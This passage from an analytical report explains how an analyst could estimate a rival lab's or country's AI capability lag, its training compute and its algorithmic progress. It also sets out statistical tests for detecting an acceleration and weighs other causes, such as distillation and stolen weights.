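| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
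| Barry | China's GLM-5.3 and closed models, on cyber tests | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |

The differences between skills can be large. The British and American governments tested an earlier Moonshot model for UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

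The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows daily until the follower releases something better. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis had already scored the model but Moonshot had not yet released the weights, the lag would have been 56 days by Raschka's method. An analyst who wants a trend should compare lags at the same point in the cycle, such as the day of release.

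Frontier scores rise in jumps, so even the lag at a model's release is ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with 139.3 points on Epoch AI's index. No American frontier model had a matching score, because the frontier had moved from 136.6 points with o1-mini to 142.7 with o1. R1 came out 130 days after o1-mini and 34 days after o1. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing with the model below overestimates the lag and comparing with the one above underestimates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's frontier and measure the distance between the lines.

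A gap in points does not convert into months at a fixed rate either. The average open-weight gap in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. But Epoch AI measured a gap of only four months, which suggests that the frontier had recently been rising faster than its average. When the frontier speeds up, a rival's gap can grow in points while it shrinks in months.

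For measuring a rival's pace, the change in the lag matters more than its size. If the lag stays at seven months, the rival is improving as fast as the leader was seven months earlier. The lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

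### Estimating the compute

The second step is harder, because training leaves no public score. If a developer publishes enough about a model, an analyst can use a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The result is a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens.

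Epoch AI publishes such estimates with a label for how confident it is in each.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
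| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

The three Chinese open-weight models each used roughly a fifteenth of the compute estimated for GPT-5. The least certain Chinese figure is for Qwen3-Max, whose weights Alibaba has not released. Epoch AI gives no figure for most recent American models, including all of Anthropic's from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5. An American analyst can therefore know more about the compute used for a Chinese open-weight model than a Chinese analyst can know about the compute used for Claude.

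When a lab discloses only some details of a model, estimates of its training compute can vary widely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). If an analyst knew only this total, and guessed that 2% to 5% of the parameters were active and that Moonshot trained the model on 30 to 60 trillion tokens, the estimate would range from 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Published weights narrow the guess about active parameters, since anyone can inspect the architecture, but they do not reveal the number of training tokens.

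The rule also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and omits the later stage in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the results. 祁 notes that training agents this way takes a growing amount of compute. An analyst who misses that growth will mistake the resulting gains for better algorithms.

Another way to estimate compute is to start from the hardware:

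training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieve 40% of that for 90 days, would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for GPT-5. A satellite photograph or a utility bill may help establish the size of a data centre, but it will not show what the chips are doing. Companies also need chips to serve customers and to run experiments, which can take far more compute than the final training run. A company's chip count therefore sets an upper limit on the compute used in its largest training run, but the actual amount may be far lower.

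Even the ceiling can be too low, because sales records miss smuggled chips and a count of the hardware in China misses any chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A lab that trains on smuggled chips also has a reason to understate its compute, and understating it makes the lab's algorithms look better than they are. As 祁 describes, the United States has been tightening access to overseas computing power as well as chip exports, which could push Chinese labs from one hidden source to another over time.

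### Calculating the residual

With both series in hand, an analyst can separate the effect of compute from everything else. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k is how much capability rises when compute grows about 2.7-fold, which adds 1 to its natural logarithm. The number b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Of two models trained with the same compute, the one with the higher b is more capable. Turned around, the equation gives the residual:

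b = C − k × ln F

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but in little else. The estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta trained using the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.

With C fixed, F can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, when b rises by 0.297. On this estimate, developers each year needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

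The result is very sensitive to k, as the three families show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low k and are more suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Epoch AI adds that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates like these could change them by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

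All three families come from one American company. An analyst studying a Chinese lab would ideally estimate k from that lab's own models, but developers often distil their smaller models from larger ones. A distilled model's capability depends partly on the compute used to train the larger model, so a family that includes distilled models gives a misleading estimate of k.

A rough calculation for China is still possible. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 that November. Their estimated compute was almost the same, so nearly all of the 5.7-point rise is residual. A k of 0.168 corresponds to about 4 points on this index for each e-fold (roughly 2.7-fold) increase in compute. At that rate, efficiency rose fourfold in nine and a half months, or a little under sixfold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of the feedback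 loop, used 6.5 points for the same increase in compute, which would make the gain only about threefold a year.

The scores add more uncertainty. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals for the two models, the rise could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.1 points. With k at 4 points, the gain over the nine and a half months could then be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 12-fold. Two models are far too few to establish a pace, even when the compute behind them is fairly well known.

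### How an error in compute spreads

Suppose an analyst believes that a rival trained a model with a third of the compute it really used. The model's score is correct, so the missing compute has to go somewhere, and the equation assigns it to b. The error is

0.168 × ln 3 = 0.185

At 0.297 a year, this is about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress that never happened.

If the analyst makes the same mistake every year, the estimated pace is still right, because every value of b is too high by the same 0.185. If the error changes, the estimated pace is wrong. Suppose last year's compute estimate was accurate, but the rival has since moved its training to rented chips abroad and this year's estimate is a third of the true figure. The residual then seems to have risen by 0.482 in the year instead of 0.297. Algorithmic progress appears to have sped up by 62%, with a yearly efficiency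 gain of almost eighteenfold instead of sixfold. A government watching for automated research could mistake the rival's extra chips for the start of a recursion.

The opposite mistake, overestimating compute, can hide a real acceleration. If the pace of the rival's algorithmic progress has doubled but the analyst overestimates this year's compute threefold, the pace will appear to have risen by less than 40%. An analyst could make this mistake by assuming that a new data centre was training a model when it was serving customers.

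Errors in the capability score have the same effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. A score three points too low would understate algorithmic progress by about five months.

A longer series reduces the effect of these errors. When the series covers three years, one threefold error in the latest compute estimate raises the apparent pace by about 21% instead of 62%. But an analyst who needs to know whether the pace has changed in the past year can't average over three. Working out how much data is needed to test for a change of slope is a separate problem.

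### Gains that depend on scale

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

Researchers tried to account for a 2024 estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. All the components they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Other improvements described in the literature contributed less than another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

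They then compared the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that took larger models.

The paper extrapolated this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. It included a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data, which also helps more at large scales. The total gain, including the smaller improvements, was 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

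If they are right, a lab's measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. A lab could adopt the transformer and then discover nothing for five years while its training runs keep growing. Its models would become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM of the same size, but no more efficient relative to its first transformer. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method the analyst chooses as the baseline.

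The same thing can happen in the residual. Suppose the analyst uses a k of 0.168, but the rival has methods that benefit more from scale, with a true k of 0.20. If the rival's compute grows tenfold, b appears to rise by

(0.20 − 0.168) × ln 10 = 0.074

This looks like three months of algorithmic progress, even though the rival has only used more chips. Unlike the errors in the previous examples, this error occurs even when the analyst knows the rival's compute exactly. To avoid it, the analyst would have to know how k changes from one generation of methods to the next. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they lacked the data to test for it.

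The evidence for scale-dependence also has limits. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the estimates for larger models are extrapolations across many orders of magnitude. The experiments also covered changes to pre-training only up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Later improvements may depend either less or more on scale.

Chinese labs have trained their models with much less compute than American labs, so they may have gained less from methods that pay off mainly at large scales. If one of them suddenly obtained far more chips, it could get some of those gains at once. Its capability would rise by more than the usual value of k predicts, and an analyst would mistake the excess for a burst of research.

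### Catch-up rates and the dispute over them

For years the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was much lower than sixfold a year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI used data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this with two later estimates of about threefold and fourfold a year.

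*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post written for MIRI on the forum LessWrong, argued for far higher estimates, though only for catch-up progress. For each of a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index, it listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The weighted average of the slopes was a 57-fold fall each year, and the median was 16-fold.

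Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models easy to beat. The author reran the analysis without these two models. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that the objection was wrong.

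Shah's other objections held up better. The slopes for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks. And reasoning models use some of their compute when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include, so newer models can seem to need less compute than they do.

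Shah's view ended up close to that of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress, and the paper's best guess, after allowing for other evidence, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Shah forecast that some model would reach 65 within a year with about 3 × 10²³, or about one-thirteenth as much. The date has passed, but later scores cannot test the forecast directly because Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the index in January 2026.

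In the LessWrong analysis, the median saving among followers, including American ones, was 16-fold in a year, so the same saving by a Chinese lab would not show that its research was outpacing the American frontier. It is fairer to compare the lab with other followers, such as American makers of open-weight models, over the same period and at the same capability level.

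## Testing whether the pace has changed

Once an analyst has a series of capability scores for a rival, the next step is to test whether the slope has changed. Looking at a chart isn't enough, because scores rise in jumps, and two or three strong releases in a row can look like an acceleration when the underlying pace is steady.

### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest test fits two straight lines that meet at a break date, T:

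before T: C = a + s₁ × t

after T: C = a + s₁ × T + s₂ × (t − T)

Here C is capability, t is time, a is the starting level, and s₁ and s₂ are the old and new slopes. A computer tries many values of the break date T, fits the best pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest errors. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if s₂/s₁ exceeds 2.

Climate researchers have a similar problem. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) uses the example of global temperatures, where a single straight line fitted to the data gives one average rate of warming and does not show any date when warming sped up or slowed down.

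Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, and choosing the break date freely improves the fit further. A bend will therefore appear even in a series whose pace never changed, so the analyst needs to know how large a bend chance alone would produce. *TasteVal*, the test of AI research taste, for example, tried a break at the release date of each frontier model, except those too close to either end of the data, and recorded the largest improvement over a single line. It then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand showed as large an improvement as the real data.

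The estimated break in the trend was on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The same search showed no clear acceleration in the quality of the same models' final results on the same tasks when compute use was ignored. Chance alone would produce a break at least as large as the largest one in those results 12% of the time.

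### Delays and false alarms in simulations

Ho and colleagues tried their test on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In their example settings, 600 models appear over a decade and capability rises by 0.55 units a year until 2027, when the pace is multiplied by two, four or eight. (One unit is about 24 points on Epoch AI's index.) Each model is scored on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks. The test uses only these scores, so it must estimate the models' capabilities before checking whether the pace changed.

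With moderate noise (random scatter around the trend), the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every developer's models accelerated. Noise affected detection time most, and the average delay grew 4.1-fold as noise rose from half to four times the baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

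The researchers also ran the test on data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. An analyst who ran such a test separately on three developers would have a 76% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

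The rate is high partly because the rule depends only on the ratio of the slopes, not on how uncertain they are. Shortly after a supposed break, the new slope is estimated from a few models, and one strong release can double it.

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, reports better results for a simulated detector of acceleration that is itself increasing. It detected 95% of such cases with 5% false alarms at low noise, and 85% with 15% false alarms at high noise. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%, because the simulated data and the target were different. Orban did not test the detector on real capability scores, and it would probably need far more data points than one developer supplies, because it has to estimate how fast an acceleration is changing.

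### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied their test to real models, it placed a break in April 2024. The slope of the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This was just under their threshold of 2, so the test did not detect an acceleration that later studies treat as real. Ho and colleagues point to a similar change in METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four.

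Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from December 2025, repeated the exercise with 17 frontier models and again found a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines fit the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Under the stricter of two such penalties, they still fit better in about 80% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. So 17 models were enough to show that progress had probably accelerated, but not whether the pace had doubled or in which year the change began.

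Curves other than a bent line can also describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to models released before a cut-off, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting past data, because a curve that follows random scatter will usually predict badly.

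They did this for four measures of capability:

| Measure | Best description | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yes |
| METR's task length, on a logarithmic scale | The same | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | The same | Yes |
| WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code | One straight line | No sign of it |

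Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. On the three measures that accelerated, they brought a one-time jump in scores, after which scores rose two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves predicted scores almost as well as this pattern did, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML may be an exception because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. It is also weak evidence of a steady pace, since its data covers only about a year before reasoning models. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

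Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year at the frontier is the pace for reasoning models, and the pace for non-reasoning models was only 6. The ratio, about 2.3, would have crossed the threshold that the bent line narrowly missed. The results differ partly because the two methods treat the jump in September 2024 differently. The reasoning trend began that month almost 5 points above the non-reasoning one, equal to four months of progress at the new pace. Two lines that have to meet can only approximate a jump with an earlier or steeper second line, which may be why the bent-line fits put the break five months before the first reasoning model.

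The choice of curve matters even more for forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for the abilities of base models and another for the gains from reasoning, and predicts that progress will soon level off. The paper evaluates its curves by how well they match the data used to fit them. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of levelling off by June 2026, when the frontier was still on the 14-point trend.

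### How large a change to look for

A test that looks for a doubling of capability growth would miss a doubling of algorithmic progress. In the estimates by Ho and colleagues, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms and data supply about 0.30 and more compute supplies the rest. If algorithmic progress doubles, the total becomes

0.25 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.85 units a year

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would raise capability growth to only about 1.5 times its old pace. Algorithmic progress would have to rise 2.8-fold for capability growth to double. Estimates of the contribution of algorithms range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a doubling could raise the overall pace to between 1.2 and 1.9 times the old one, which is still below the threshold of 2.

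An analyst could lower the threshold to 1.5 and accept more false alarms. The analyst could also run the test on the residual, whose slope would fully double, but errors in the compute estimates could then produce false bends.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. If a model's capability rises steadily on Epoch AI's index, the length of task it can complete grows exponentially, so a chart of task length in plain hours would seem to show a permanent acceleration. *General capability* argues that the two charts show the same progress on different vertical axes and that neither axis truly measures ability. If so, a pace can be steady only relative to a particular scale. The analyst can still test whether growth on a given scale has departed from its earlier pattern, but should choose the scale before looking at the new data.

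Epoch AI also revises its index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the data Epoch AI used in December 2025 and 146.5 in its September 2026 data, a difference equal to about seven weeks of frontier progress. The index moved to a new statistical model in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The analyst has to rerun the whole test after each revision.

### Waiting for one rival's releases

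A government watching one foreign developer has much less data than the simulations did. The following example is illustrative. A rival releases a model every two months, and the analyst already knows the old slope and the date on which the pace may have changed. After each release, the analyst fits a line to all the models since that date and compares its slope with the old one. The uncertainty in the new slope, called its standard error, is

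standard error = σ / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

Here t is each model's release date in years and σ is the typical scatter of the models around their trend. The analyst reports an acceleration if the slope has risen by at least two standard errors.

Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress doubles, which adds 0.30 units a year to the slope, and σ is 0.1 units. With five releases, the standard error is 0.19, so the slope would have to rise by at least 0.38 to count as a change. With six releases, the standard error falls to 0.143 and the required rise to 0.29, just below 0.30. The sixth release comes 10 months after the first. If σ is 0.2 units, the analyst needs ten releases, which take 18 months.

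Larger accelerations show up sooner:

| Algorithmic progress | Added slope (units a year) | Wait at a scatter of 0.1 | Wait at a scatter of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.30 | 6 releases, 10 months | 10 releases, 18 months |
| Triples | 0.60 | 4 releases, 6 months | 6 releases, 10 months |
| Rises fivefold | 1.20 | 3 releases, 4 months | 4 releases, 6 months |
| Rises tenfold | 2.70 | 2 releases, 2 months | 3 releases, 4 months |

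These waits are optimistic. For a doubling, they give only slightly better than even odds of detection, because random scatter will push the estimated slope below its true value about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires eight releases (14 months) at the lower scatter and twelve (22 months) at the higher. An analyst who also had to estimate the old slope from an equal number of earlier releases would need about that long just to reach roughly even odds. Not knowing when the pace changed would lengthen the wait further.

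The simulations detected a doubling within two to three months largely because they pooled many developers. Under their conditions of 60 models a year, a scatter of 0.05 units and a doubling of the whole capability trend, the formula gives nearly the same answer: detection takes 12 models, or just over two months. With only one developer's six releases a year, the wait rises to 4 months. If only algorithmic progress doubles, the wait is 6 months, and if the scatter is 0.1 units, it is 10. Pooling works when the whole industry speeds up, as it did in 2024, but if a single rival automates its research, other developers' releases don't help detect it.

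Moonshot comes close to the example. Epoch AI's September data include six Moonshot releases over the year to July 2026, from Kimi K2 at 140.6 points to Kimi K3 at 157.3. A straight line through them rises by 13.7 points a year, with a scatter of about 2 points, or 0.08 units. Two standard errors on this slope are 4.7 points, so the true pace could plausibly be from 9 to 18 points a year. A doubling of algorithmic progress would add about 7 points a year. The slope also depends on which models are included. It rises to 15.5 without Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored slightly below the model before it. Other developers release less regularly. Nearly five months passed between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and such a gap provides no new data for the test.

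Anthropic ran a slope test on its own models in April 2026, in the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. It used its own version of the index, built mostly from internal benchmarks, and tried a break date at each of the three previous models. The new slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on the date. Anthropic had far better data on its models than a foreign government would have, but it still had only a few models on its frontier and few benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest one precisely.

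To guard against false alarms, Anthropic also repeated the analysis as of each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. This shows whether every new model looks like a break when it first comes out. A foreign analyst could do the same with a rival's past models.

A single strong release does little to establish a new trend. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on the post explains that both results come from the same Anthropic scores, which the outside estimate converts so that it can include OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind the industry's frontier, so Mythos Preview could be far ahead of Anthropic's trend without being ahead of the industry's. Anthropic's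 next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the earlier trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it could not show whether progress at Anthropic's frontier had sped up.

Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next frontier model's score 90% of the time. In early June 2026 the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9 points, with the trend at about 162. A model would have had to score about 5 points above the trend to fall outside the top of the band, which is more than four months of progress at the trend's rate.

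### Checking after every release

In practice, a government would want an updated answer after each model release rather than after a planned number of releases, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. In the illustrative example, a single check has about a 2% chance of a false alarm when the pace has not changed. Checking after every release from the third to the tenth raises the chance of at least one false alarm to roughly 10%.

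Ho and colleagues suggest that sequential tests, which statisticians designed for repeated checking, could improve on their method. A common one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. After each release, the analyst updates a running total:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + z − k)

Here z is how far the new model lies above the old trend line, divided by the usual scatter. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops small deviations from building up. An alarm sounds when the running total S reaches a limit h. One lucky release raises S, but ordinary releases then bring it back down. If the pace has increased, each new model tends to lie further above the old line than the last, so S climbs faster and faster.

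Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table applies CUSUM to the same rival after its pace of algorithmic progress doubles. The delays don't account for chance variation, and the false alarm figures assume the analyst knows the old trend exactly.

| Limit h | Delay at a scatter of 0.1 | Delay at a scatter of 0.2 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 14 months | About 20 years |
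| 5 | 10 months | 16 months | More than 150 years |

CUSUM seems to do better than the slope test on both counts, but it relies heavily on the old trend line. If the analyst's estimate of the old slope is too low by 0.1 units a year, an error within Epoch AI's 90% interval for the frontier before 2024, the rival's models will drift above the line even though their pace hasn't changed. With a scatter of 0.1 units and a limit of 3, CUSUM would typically raise a false alarm after 18 months. A one-off jump as large as the one that came with reasoning models would also set it off within three releases, even if progress then continued at the old pace.

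The slope test is unaffected by a jump at the break date, because it lets the new line start at any height. An analyst could therefore use CUSUM as an early warning and then use the slope test, which takes longer, to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a jump caused by a single good idea.

All these tests work best if the pace changes abruptly. Epoch AI cautions that real accelerations might be more continuous and need methods designed for that. Automation that spreads through a lab task by task would probably raise the pace gradually. If it initially sped up algorithmic progress by 20%, the slope would rise by only 0.06 units a year. With a scatter of 0.1 units and a release every two months, the slope test would need 17 releases, or 32 months, to detect that rise.

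## Ruling out other causes of fast progress

An acceleration that survives statistical testing shows that something has changed at the rival's lab. If the cause is automated research, the gains should be mostly confined to that lab, last as long as the automation does, and continue after the lab matches the best foreign models. Copying, theft, new ideas and extra spending can all produce a similar acceleration, but each usually lacks at least one of these three features.

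### Distillation

A lab that distils trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it benefits from the stronger model's training without using that compute itself. An outside estimate of the lab's compute doesn't include the stronger model's training, so the whole benefit appears in the residual as if it were algorithmic progress.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the labs using IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

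| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
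| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges.

In July, the Trump administration also accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms in a joint advisory on 8 September, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot later that month.

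China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After an earlier accusation, Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared in June. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected in July that nobody had produced evidence against Moonshot. Anthropic has since published details, but they come from its own records, and it competes with the labs it accuses.

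Even if the counts are all right, they don't measure how much the labs' models gained. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects after the February report, the researcher Nathan Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Moonshot and MiniMax together had perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to help, since Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used 20 billion at the comparable stage. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs.

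The September report weakens the argument about DeepSeek, because it counts about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. But the way labs train reasoning models gives another reason for doubt. Distilled answers give a model a good start, but it then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Another model's answers cannot replace that practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the large gains come from this second stage. In August, Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* added that distillation matters less as labs spend more on reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its answers. Both authors have a stake in the question, since Zyphra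 also distils and Lambert builds open models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. A threefold saving would inflate the residual by about seven and a half months of progress, the same as underestimating compute threefold. If a lab has distilled at the same rate for years, its models are better than its own research alone would have produced, but its pace has not necessarily changed. A lab that has just started distilling, or has found a much better teacher model, will seem to accelerate.

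Distillation leaves several traces. The teacher model's owner can see unusual traffic. The student's gains should follow the teacher's releases and be largest in the teacher's strongest skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some distilled models also generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's written reasoning.

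Distillation may also raise scores unevenly. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, but only 34% on a set of science questions, against 72%. Automated research could also favour mathematics, so this pattern only suggests distillation. It would be more informative if the lab lost access to the teacher model. If it then kept up its new pace for a generation or two, distillation would be a poor explanation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would set some labs back temporarily and hurt independent start-ups most.

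### Stolen weights, stolen methods and published ideas

The public accusations against Chinese labs mostly concern the use of American models' outputs, but a lab could also steal a model's weights. It would then match the victim's model almost at once, with very little training compute and no intermediate models. The residual would jump in a single release and then grow at its old rate. If the thief published the weights, the victim could compare them with its own.

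An analyst should still worry if progress stays fast after such a leap. A lab that stole a model capable of doing research could use it to automate research, so the automation might have begun with the theft.

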